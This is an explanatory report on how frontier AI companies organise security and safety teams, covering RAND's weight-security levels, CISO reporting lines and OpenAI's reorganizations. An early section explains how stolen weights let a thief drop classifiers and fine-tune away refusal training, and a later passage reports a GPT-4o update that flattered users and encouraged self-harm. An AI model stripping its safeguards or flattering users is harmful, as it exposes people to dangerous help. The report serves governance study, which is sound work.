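# Where security teams sit inside frontier AI companies, and who answers for the security that AI safety depends on

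## What security teams and safety teams do, and why safety depends on security

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the standard examples; Meta, Microsoft and xAI also train large models. Frontier developers' main products are large language models, general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, warns that models at this level may bring new safety and security risks.

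The companies employ different staff for those two kinds of risk. A security team protects systems, research secrets and the models themselves from theft by outsiders or employees. Its head is usually called the chief information security officer, or CISO. A safety organization, which may be one department or several scattered teams, studies and reduces the harm that the models can do. Making models resist trick prompts is part of the safety work because it concerns how the model behaves, though engineers sometimes also class it as security.

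Security and safety teams both have a stake in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they are so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs little more than computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent for roughly 750 words of text.

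### The daily work

Security teams spend much of their effort on access control, which means deciding who can work with the weights and through what software. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that a company could secure its weights only by cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software eases the dispute somewhat, because most researchers need to run or adjust a model but few need to read the raw file. A company can give them a tool for running and adjusting the model without letting them copy the weights.

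Security teams use intrusion detection because they assume somebody will get in anyway. They log every contact with the weights, set alarms for unusual patterns, plant decoys and pay outside teams to attempt a theft. The size of the weights helps them, because frontier weights run to terabytes and copying out a single terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than eleven days. One proposal is therefore to cap the rate at which data can leave machines that have access to weights. Some of RAND's experts thought this would be extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

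Spies can also bribe or blackmail a company's employees, or get a candidate of their own hired. Security teams respond by tying access to job roles, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive steps, and watching for unusual behavior. RAND's experts agreed on little at the high end, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Safety staff work on what the model does. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and look for signs that it does not. Capability testers study what the model could help a malicious user do, for example by asking it about pathogens or giving it hacking tasks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's published rules for increasingly dangerous models, describes a controlled experiment in which some participants get the model, others of similar skill do not, and the testers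 compare how far each group gets. Misuse teams build the safeguards that customers encounter. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers.

### How a theft undoes the safeguards

Suppose a company has trained a model that can provide enough chemistry to help someone make a nerve agent. When a user asks for instructions, the model refuses, because the company added refusal training after the model had learned chemistry. If that training fails, a classifier on the company's servers can cut off the conversation. Expert testers have spent weeks attacking the two safeguards together and found the combination good enough for release.

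If someone copies the weights, the classifier no longer applies, because it is a separate program on the company's machines and the thief has no reason to install one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external tools of this kind trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. Usage logs and account bans stop working too. Only the refusal training is left, because it is part of the weights.

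The thief can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further, in this case on examples of dangerous questions with helpful answers. The model then stops refusing but keeps its knowledge of chemistry. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that refusal training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for under 1% of what a model cost to train. Based on reported training costs, that is at most $780,000 for GPT-4 and $2 million for Gemini Ultra. Anthropic chose the 1% ceiling to define dangerous models rather than measuring the actual cost, which is probably much lower. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes the safeguards on open-weight models (those with published weights) as quick and cheap to remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable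 their safeguards.

The company also cannot take back a stolen model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A stolen model is in the same position, except that nobody decided it was safe to release.

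The refusals, the classifier, the monitoring and the test results that justified the release all depended on the developer having sole control of the weights. In this report, "the dependency" means this reliance of safety measures on security.

Some safeguards can survive the theft of a model. Developers can filter dangerous material from the training data, and a thief cannot easily extract chemistry that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which removing whole scientific fields made safeguards more durable, though one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Overall, they think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious.

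The dependency also ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, since guarding any one copy is then pointless. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all protected their frontier weights, while OpenAI and Google had released the weights of less capable models. At these three companies, then, the dependency still applies to the most capable models, whose theft would matter most. Elsewhere, RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

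### RAND's five security levels

How much security a company needs depends on who is trying to break in. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill, time and money. It defined a security level (SL) for each class. The measures in the right-hand column are examples from much longer lists.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | A measure that RAND lists |
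|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals after an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Several people approve sensitive access |
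| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on data leaving the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level means that a particular class of attacker will probably fail. The measures listed for it are RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to reach that level, and RAND wrote that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 need but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. So if a company announces that it has reached SL4, competent people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it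 has.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside commentary, estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3. If that is about right, the nerve-agent model would be reasonably safe from a criminal gang but not from a determined intelligence service.

RAND reissued the report in June 2024 with minor corrections, and later work has extended its scale without changing the original levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scale from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them, which can leak in a short conversation. It renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and adds five "insight security levels", so a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2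 on its know-how. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, turns the top level into detailed controls. Security staff from the frontier companies contributed to it.

### Who sets, meets, judges and waives

A security level has no effect until a company adopts it as a requirement and someone implements it. This involves four roles: setting the requirement, meeting it, judging whether the company has met it, and waiving or changing it.

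In the nerve-agent example, before the theft, a policy lead in the safety organization writes the requirement that the company reach SL3 before releasing the model. The CISO has to meet it, and spends a year cutting access and rebuilding the servers. A risk officer who works for neither of them reads the evidence and decides whether the company has reached SL3. The chief executive can release the model anyway, or have the requirement rewritten so that SL2 is enough.

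If the weights are then stolen, who answers for the loss depends on what went wrong. If a foreign intelligence service took them, the policy lead set the requirement too low at SL3. If the thief found a forgotten copy on a research server, the CISO failed to meet the requirement. If the risk officer knew about that copy and passed the company anyway, the risk officer failed to judge the company properly. If everyone reported the gap and the chief executive launched anyway because a competitor was about to, the chief executive is responsible.

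Research on regulation makes some of the same distinctions. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards treats requirements, verification and enforcement as separate elements. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for it, which implies that setting requirements and judging practices take different knowledge. The power to waive requirements matters more inside a company than under a regulator, because a company bound only by its own policy can amend that policy but cannot exempt itself from a statute.

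One person may hold several of the roles. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues make the chief security officer or a site security manager the authority that accredits a secure facility, so the same office, or one close to it, both meets the security requirements and judges whether they are met. The head of security knows the systems best, and a company has good reason to limit who sees the systems' weak points. But security managers then assess their own work, which the "three lines of defense" model of corporate risk management is meant to prevent.

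An organization chart shows whether the CISO reports to the chief executive, a head of engineering or a chief lawyer. This matters a lot for meeting the security requirement, because the CISO's manager controls budget and headcount and settles arguments with researchers who want fewer restrictions. The chart shows much less about who writes the requirement, who judges whether it has been met and who can waive it. Someone on a policy team with no link to security may write it, and a committee that appears on no chart may judge it. The board may have the power to waive it on paper, while whoever schedules launches has that power in practice. RAND's measures for SL4 include a security team "empowered to not compromise security" when other parts of the company push back, and two companies with identical charts could differ on this. The head of safety, whose safeguards fail if the weights get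 out, may hold none of the four roles.

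## What a reporting line decides

A CISO's manager controls the security budget, settles disputes between security staff and researchers, and hears bad news before anyone higher up does. In practice, the manager also decides whether the CISO can stop other people's work.

Suppose a company requires two people to approve any access to a model's weights, the kind of measure RAND lists for SL3. Two hundred researchers each need access twice a week, and they wait forty minutes each time for the second approval. If they can do nothing else while they wait, the company loses about 270 hours of research a week, the work of nearly seven people. The benefit is that a bribed employee can no longer copy the weights alone.

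The CISO needs money for software to handle the requests and for staff to answer them at night, and the manager decides whether to provide it. The head of research objects that the rule will delay a launch, and the dispute goes up to the first manager above them both. A month later, the CISO sees in the logs that engineers are approving each other's requests within seconds, plainly without reading them, and reports this to the manager, who may or may not pass it on. The CISO would like to suspend the worst team's access, but it is the week before the launch, and without the manager's backing the suspension will soon be reversed.

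CISOs at ordinary companies also face disagreements over budgets and pressure to withhold bad news. *The CISO Report* (2025), from the software company Splunk, surveyed CISOs and board members. Only 29% of the CISOs thought their budget was adequate, compared with 41% of the board members, and 21% of the CISOs said they had been pressured not to report a compliance issue. The survey figure does not identify who applied the pressure. If it was the CISO's own manager, a CISO with nobody else senior to report to had little protection.

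### The two-person rule under four managers

If the CISO reports to the chief technology officer (CTO) or head of engineering, that manager runs the servers that hold the weights and oversees many of the people who use them. When researchers complain, this manager can have engineers build a tool that lets researchers run the model without opening the raw file, rather than just pick a side. Such a tool might cut eighty requests a day to a handful. No other manager below the chief executive can order that work directly. Fortune (2024) reports one practitioner's view that the CTO is the best manager for a CISO after the chief executive.

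A technology chief who oversees the security team is also responsible for the launch date. This manager sees every week how much a security rule delays the work, but doesn't see any theft it prevents. That makes it tempting to exempt the launch team from the rule, and because both teams report to the same person, the dispute can be settled without anyone outside engineering hearing about it.

A CISO who reports directly to the chief executive can argue with the technology chief as an equal. The head of research has to request a security exemption from someone who will also be held responsible for a theft. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* says this placement also shows the whole company that security is a core business concern, and that CISOs who have it can count on top management's support for large projects.

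The chief executive has little time for access requests, though, and may want the launch more than anyone. The CISO still needs engineers to build the access tool, and they report to someone else, who can give it low priority. If the chief executive grants the exemption, only the board is left to object, and few employees want to take a complaint about the chief executive to the board.

A chief risk officer or chief lawyer isn't responsible for shipping models, so a launch delay affects them little. They are also used to recording exceptions. They might give the launch team a two-week exemption in writing, with a name and a reason, whereas a head of engineering might have agreed to it verbally with no end date.

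The American credit bureau Equifax, which announced an enormous data breach in September 2017, is the standard warning against this placement. Its security chief reported to the chief legal officer. According to Krebs on Security (2018), the company had moved the post there about ten years earlier because the security chief of the day could not get along with the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs a company's IT. New people took over both jobs, but the split remained, and the two departments rarely spoke. A congressional report on the breach called the result an "accountability gap", as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*. The same report blamed fast growth and old custom-built systems too, so the reporting line was one cause among several. The two-person rule could fail in such a company if the legal chief approved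 it, engineering never installed it on the research servers, and each department assumed that the other had checked. A lawyer is also badly placed to judge the engineers' claim that the rule would break overnight training runs. A risk chief may do better, but TechTarget warns against that arrangement when the risk program is immature and its head lacks experience, resources or access to the leadership.

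The head of safety has the clearest reason to want the rule, since a theft would undo the safety team's work. Safety staff share the catastrophic threat model behind the rule, and they know which models need it most. If capability testers find that a new model gives real help with nerve agents, a manager in charge of both safety and security can tighten access to that model the next day without changing access to older ones. An engineering chief or a lawyer would need persuading first.

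However, safety leaders seldom control infrastructure. Someone else usually runs the servers and the login system and manages the engineers who would build the access tool, so the head of safety has to win the same argument that the CISO was losing. Safety teams also have a stake in the delay. Alignment researchers who study a model's internal workings are among the few people who need the raw weights, and they would wait forty minutes like everyone else. A head of safety might neglect much of a CISO's work, such as stopping fraudulent emails or protecting billing records, because it has no obvious link to catastrophic risk. But an attacker who wants the weights may well begin with a fraudulent email.

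A company can repair some of these weaknesses without changing the reporting line. It could leave the CISO under the engineering chief but require the chief executive to sign every exemption and show the board a list each quarter. Research on boards gives this idea some support. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes findings that good oversight depends less on how often a CISO briefs the board than on deep discussion and clear rules about who decides what.

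### Where companies put their CISOs

Most recent counts put the largest share of CISOs under a technology executive, but they differ widely on how many report to the chief executive. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) presents a survey of 662 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Between April and November 2025, 64% of them reported into IT and 36% to business leaders. CSO Online's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) puts 11% under the chief executive, 5% under a chief risk officer and 5% under legal counsel.

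The recruiter Heidrick & Struggles got a very different answer from 371 CISOs in summer 2025. Its *2025 Global Chief Information Security Officer Compensation Survey* (2026) reports that 42% report to the chief executive, three times the previous year's share, and 30% to a CIO or CTO, down from about half. Companies do not usually reorganize that fast, so the shift seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered the survey than a change in reporting lines. Splunk's figures are another reason for some caution about the share reporting to the chief executive. Splunk first published that 82% of CISOs report directly to the chief executive, then corrected "report" to "interact".

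Company size explains part of the disagreement between surveys. In Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026), based on more than 625 security leaders, 32% of CISOs at companies with fewer than 500 employees report to the chief executive, compared with only 3% at companies with more than 10,000. The share reporting to a CIO rises from 7% to 47% between the same two groups. A survey that reaches more small companies will therefore find a larger share of CISOs reporting to the chief executive.

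For frontier developers, the more relevant figure from the same survey is probably the 30 to 32% of CISOs who report to a CTO or senior engineering leader. Most of the older debate is about reporting to the CIO, who often oversees only office systems such as laptops and email. Fortune describes the tension this creates when a CISO has to govern all of a company's technology but reports to someone who controls only part of it. At an AI developer, engineering normally runs the research and product servers that hold the model weights. A CTO therefore controls more of the relevant systems than a typical CIO, but also has a larger stake in keeping researchers fast.

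### Whether the reporting line affects breaches

The most quoted figures come from a survey of more than 9,000 people by the accounting firm PwC and two trade magazines. CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) reports that organizations with the CISO under the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those with the CISO under the chief executive. The column presents the difference without adjusting for company size, which matters because large companies have more to lose and, in the Hitch Partners figures, are much more likely to put the CISO under the CIO.

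A 2018 study by Steinbart and colleagues came closer to testing the reporting line itself. According to Gao's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, the study found that companies whose CISO reported outside IT had fewer security-related weaknesses in their internal controls, and that they detected and stopped more attacks. The result on attacks is hard to interpret, since a company may stop more attacks because it defends itself better or because it faces more of them.

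Gao's own work compares CISOs who report inside and outside IT at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large and smaller American firms, but it measures profits. Companies that paid more attention to security tended to have lower operating income, and this link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. Gao argues that access controls slow employees down, as in the example of the two-person rule. The result suggests that reporting outside IT may make security less costly to the business, but it does not show that the company is harder to steal from.

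Other studies have data on actual breaches but look at different executives. Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, examined companies from 2003 to 2008 and found breaches less likely where an IT executive sat in the top management team. A poster of the work, Kwon, Rees and Wang's *Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status*, lists 232 breaches at public companies, which the researchers found through newswires, so it misses any breach that a company kept quiet. The estimated effect in the poster was −0.366 with a standard error of 0.215, which is fairly weak evidence, and a finding about IT executives may not apply to CISOs.

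The manager's attitude and expertise may matter as much as their job title. *Does CIO risk appetite matter?* (2019) links cautious CIOs to fewer breaches, especially when the chief executive is also cautious. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, finds fewer breaches under chief executives with IT expertise. On this evidence, a CISO might be better off reporting to a careful technology chief than to a chief executive who is impatient with security.

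Another problem with all of these comparisons is that companies don't choose their reporting lines at random. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, studied companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. CISOs in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the CIO. A company with its first CISO differs from one on its third in many ways besides the reporting line. A breach can also lead a company to change its reporting line. Equifax put its CISO under the chief executive after the breach, so a comparison using 2018 reporting lines would have counted it as a breached company with the supposedly safer arrangement.

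Better evidence may be coming. *From Oversight to Resilience* (Varghese and Bui, 2026) describes a study in progress that extracts reporting lines from American companies' annual filings and links them to what happened after breaches. It calls the existing evidence limited. Even a good result would apply only partly to frontier developers. Breach studies rely on hundreds of incidents that became public, many of them thefts of customer records. There are only a few frontier developers and very few known thefts of frontier weights, and a foreign intelligence service that stole weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The studies make it plausible that a reporting line outside IT helps, but they don't show how much it would help against a foreign intelligence service, or whether a line outside engineering would do the same.

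### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have mostly focused on how bad news gets reported and on the CISO's independence. New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500 (*New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, 2017), was amended in November 2023. It now requires the CISO to report in writing at least once a year to the senior governing body, usually the board, and to report material problems promptly to the board or senior officers. The yearly report must include plans for fixing "material inadequacies" (Ropes & Gray, 2023). Board members must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it and must provide sufficient resources. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard, the CISO and the company's top executive must also certify together each year that the company complied, or admit in writing that it did not.

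The rule lets the company choose the CISO's manager, but it limits that manager's power to keep bad news from going further. If engineers were approving each other's requests without reading them and the CISO judged this to be material, the technology chief could not lawfully keep it inside engineering, and the chief executive would hesitate to sign the certificate. The rule does less to give the CISO control over money. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, discussed wording that would have given the CISO "adequate authority" and the ability to direct sufficient resources. According to Ropes & Gray, the final amendment places the duty to provide resources on the board.

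In 2014 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued standards for the largest ones that separated the people who take risks from those who monitor the risks. The consultancy Protiviti (2021) credits the standards with moving bank CISOs from reporting to the CIO to reporting to the chief risk officer, the head of audit, the finance chief or the chief executive.

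Even in finance, regulation has not removed the tension between who is accountable for security and who has authority over it. *A Leadership Framework to Help Executives Address the Challenge of Cybersecurity Governance* (Psaroulis, Bongiovanni and Jerram, 2026) reports this tension from interviews with 31 leaders in the sector. An AI developer could adopt New York's annual report and joint signature as company policy, but it could not recreate the regulator, which licenses banks and can punish a false certificate.

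### The three lines of defense

The bank standards of 2014 drew on the three lines of defense model, which assigns responsibility for risk inside a company. The first line is the managers who make the product and handle the risks it creates. The second is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who help and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, a department independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the board. For the two-person rule, engineers install the approval system, a risk team reads the logs and questions the exemptions, and an auditor checks whether the risk team reads the logs.

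The three lines of defense model spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organization followed the model, excluding respondents who had never heard of it. He found no public evidence in 2022 that large technology companies or research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted it.

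Schuett then assigns teams at an AI company to each line. Research leads and product managers form the first line, where executives such as the chief technology or chief scientific officer have final responsibility. Risk, legal and compliance teams form the second. He advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That counts somewhat against having the CISO report to safety leadership, at least if the purpose is to have someone challenge engineering. For the third line, large technology companies would have their existing auditors cover AI, while research labs would usually have to create an audit function or give the job to at least one person.

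Schuett does not assign information security to a line by name, and security work can span more than one. *The Three Lines Model in Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management* (Bongiovanni, Slapničar and colleagues, 2024) puts the staff who install security controls in the first line and those who write policies and monitor the controls in the second. A CISO's team commonly does both. The consultancy EY says the CISO can sit in either line, with drawbacks either way. A CISO in the first line can change systems quickly but has to monitor the team's own work, while one in the second line is more independent but depends on engineers to make the changes.

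In practice most companies seem to blend the two. Bongiovanni and colleagues describe 24 interviews at five multibillion-dollar organizations in 2021 and 2022. Only one, a bank, separated the people who implemented controls from those who monitored them. Managers elsewhere said threats change too fast for a layered structure, and one complained that by the time a problem reaches someone competent, "the opportunity is gone". Five organizations are a small sample, but managers at an AI company that reorganizes every few months would recognize the complaint.

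Critics of the model have more general objections. The first line's incentives favor profit over caution. The second line often sits too close to the first, knows too little to challenge it, and sees only what the first line chooses to show. Several layers of checking take money and time, and can create a false sense of security because each layer relies on the others. Schuett accepts these shortcomings but argues that they do not discredit the model as a whole, which he says has improved over the years. He agrees that duplicate checks can waste effort, but for catastrophic risks he would rather have too many checks than a gap. He also argues that auditors who report to the board give it a source of information that the executives do not control.

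These replies are reasonable, but they rest more on argument than on evidence. Schuett found no high-quality studies showing that the model as a whole reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units saw risk fall more than managers of unaudited units did. Schuett doubts that even good evidence from other industries would transfer easily, because AI companies are organized around research and their products create unusually broad risks.

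Audits can also be too slow. Bongiovanni and colleagues found that internal auditors often review parts of cybersecurity each year and take three to five years to cover all of it. A frontier developer may train and retire several models in that time, so an auditor could be checking the two-person rule for the weights of a model the company has already retired. More frequent audits would help, but they need people who understand both auditing and AI systems, and in 2022 Schuett described that profession as in its infancy.

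## Security and safety reporting lines at OpenAI

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up direct oversight of the company's security and safety teams. It isn't clear whether security had reported to him continuously until then. Safety moved to the research division under Mark Chen, and security reportedly moved to the scaling organization, which builds OpenAI's computing capacity, under the company's president, Greg Brockman. In July 2026 the head of safety moved one level further down the reporting line.

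| Period | Safety Systems team answered to | Security team answered to |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to September 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| September 2024 to March 2026 | Altman, from May 2025 at the latest | Altman, at the start and end of the period |
| March to July 2026 | Chen, reportedly | Brockman, reportedly |
| Since July 2026 | Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen | Brockman, if nothing has changed |

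OpenAI announces only some of these changes, so the table combines company statements, staff memos that reporters obtained, and some inference.

### One head of security, many heads of safety

Matt Knight became OpenAI's first security employee in 2020, when the company was a small research lab preparing to launch GPT-3, according to Storyboard18 (2026). By May 2024 he was head of security. It isn't clear who managed him in those years. He may have reported to Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer until September 2024, but when OpenAI announced her promotion to that post, it described her responsibilities as research, product and partnerships and did not mention security.

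Several teams shared the safety work. Safety Systems, led by Lilian Weng, dealt mainly with the models that customers were using. Superalignment, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI announced that team in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Preparedness, formed in late 2023 and led by MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, tested models for catastrophic risks.

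In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI named Knight as one of the committee's technical experts, alongside Mądry, Weng, the head of alignment science John Schulman and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. This gave the head of security the same standing as the safety leaders, at least on that committee.

The safety leaders soon left or changed jobs. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment the same month and moved Mądry to other research in July. Schulman left in August and Weng in November. By April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down by then, and a spokesperson told the newsletter that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

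This turnover probably made Knight's job harder. The head of security relies on whoever runs the capability tests to identify the models that need the tightest access rules. In less than a year, that contact changed from Mądry to Candela to a group of teams. A former employee told Obsolete that even insiders struggled to know which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them, and who was responsible for them. OpenAI responded by putting all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. But the chair's term lasts one year, so the head of security's contact still changes.

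Two members of Superalignment pressed for better security but had no authority over it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies badly inadequate, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. OpenAI had fired him that April over an alleged leak. He said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI told The New York Times that it was not, and disputed his description of its security. Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time". He said publicly that security was among the subjects that deserved much more of the company's effort. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That July a spokesperson told The Verge more generally that the company was proud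 of its safety record and would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

### Both teams under Altman

Murati announced her departure on September 25, 2024. In a note to staff that day, Altman made Knight chief information security officer (CISO) and listed him among the executives who would report to Altman directly. At least for a while, the CISO therefore had the reporting line that most advice recommends.

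In October OpenAI hired a second security chief, Dane Stuckey, who had spent more than ten years at the data analytics company Palantir, over six of them as its CISO. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) described him as co-CISO, sharing the role with Knight. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* gave Stuckey the title alone and called Knight head of security. Neither article explained how the two would divide the work. Knight went on to lead research and product development in security, including Aardvark, a tool that uses AI to strengthen software defenses. Stuckey may therefore have taken on more of the internal protection, but this is a guess. In 2025 an outsider could not have told which of them was responsible for protecting the model weights.

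The safety reporting line is clear from May 7, 2025, when Altman told staff, in a message that OpenAI (2025) published, that Safety Systems would "continue to report directly to me". The arrangement was therefore older, but he didn't say when it began. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng, led Safety Systems by then. Altman had made Chen chief research officer that March, and OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) charged Chen with pushing the frontier "in capability and safety". So the head of research had a duty to advance safety, while the main safety team reported to Altman.

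It is unclear who OpenAI's security team reported to in August 2025. That month, in *The power shift inside OpenAI*, The Verge listed the executives it expected to report to Altman, including Heidecke, Chen and Brockman. It also listed those expected to report to Fidji Simo, the new head of applications, including the leaders of finance, legal, policy and software engineering. Neither Knight nor Stuckey appeared on either list. The reporter may have left them out, or security may have spent some months under another executive. The security team certainly reported to Altman by March 2026, because he gave up oversight of it then.

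Because both teams were under Altman, he could settle a disagreement between Heidecke and the security chiefs directly. For example, if Heidecke wanted to halve the number of people with access to a new model's weights, and the security chiefs said they lacked the engineers to rebuild the tools, Altman could order research or infrastructure staff to help, which neither side could do alone. The weakness of this arrangement was Altman's limited time. He told The Verge that he could not run four companies and that it was an open question whether he could run one.

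### The split of March 2026

Knight resigned on January 26, 2026, and said he was confident in the security team's new leadership. Storyboard18 names no successor. Stuckey was already CISO, so he presumably continued to lead security without Knight.

Two months later Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of both safety and security. According to The Information, he said he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". He did not suggest that either team had been badly placed. In the same message he said that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model and would close its video app, Sora.

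Other outlets' summaries of The Information's report say that safety moved to the research division under Chen and security to the scaling organization under Brockman. In July, Chen announced the next reorganization of the safety teams, which supports the claim about safety. The evidence for the security team's move is still limited to those summaries. Profiles of Brockman published over the summer list many of his responsibilities, including the whole scaling organization, but do not mention the security team by name.

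If the summaries are right, Altman was still the first manager above both teams, but there was now one manager between him and each team. A head of safety who wanted tighter control of the model weights would have to convince Chen, who would then have to convince Brockman. If Brockman refused, Chen could appeal to Altman, who had just handed off both teams to make time for fundraising and data centers. The head of safety could still ask the CISO directly, which works for small requests, but large ones need a manager's approval.

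### Safety moves further into research

In July 2026 Heidecke told staff he was leaving. Zeff reported in Wired that Chen had placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and expanded her title to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, as the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out. The head of Safety Systems had been one step below Altman in 2025 and was now three steps below him.

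Chen justified the change by writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

If safety staff work with the researchers from the start, rather than first seeing the nerve-agent model two weeks before its release, they can have dangerous chemistry removed from the training data instead of just adding a classifier or asking for a delay. Filtering the data survives theft of the model better than a classifier does. If integration with research leads to more such safeguards, safety could depend somewhat less on security. Chen did not make this argument, and filtering has a mixed record, but the argument seems to support his plan.

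Critics object that the safety teams lose independence. The Next Web's version of the objection is that a team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. If Jain thinks a model isn't ready, the concern goes first to Glaese, who is now responsible for research as well as safety, and then to Chen, whose division built the model. Either can overrule Jain without Altman learning of the dispute. Under the 2025 arrangement, Heidecke could have told Altman directly.

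If Schuett is right that technical safety teams are the wrong people to challenge management about risk, moving them into research does less harm than the critics fear, as long as someone else does that. At OpenAI, that job would fall mostly to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. But Agarwal, who had chaired the advisory group, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

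In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff by subject. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) acknowledges in an update that the two accounts agree on most of the practical arrangement. They differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on self-improving AI.

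Spreading the work out like this could reasonably help, because specialists who sit next to the model builders may notice a problem earlier, and a central team can file warnings without anyone acting on them. But the CISO needs someone to weigh all the risks together and decide which model requires the strongest protection, and OpenAI says that person is now Jain.

In early August, under the new structure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' objection, that a safety team inside research can no longer delay anything. But it's only one case, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision. If Altman or the board made it, the case shows little about the safety teams' power.

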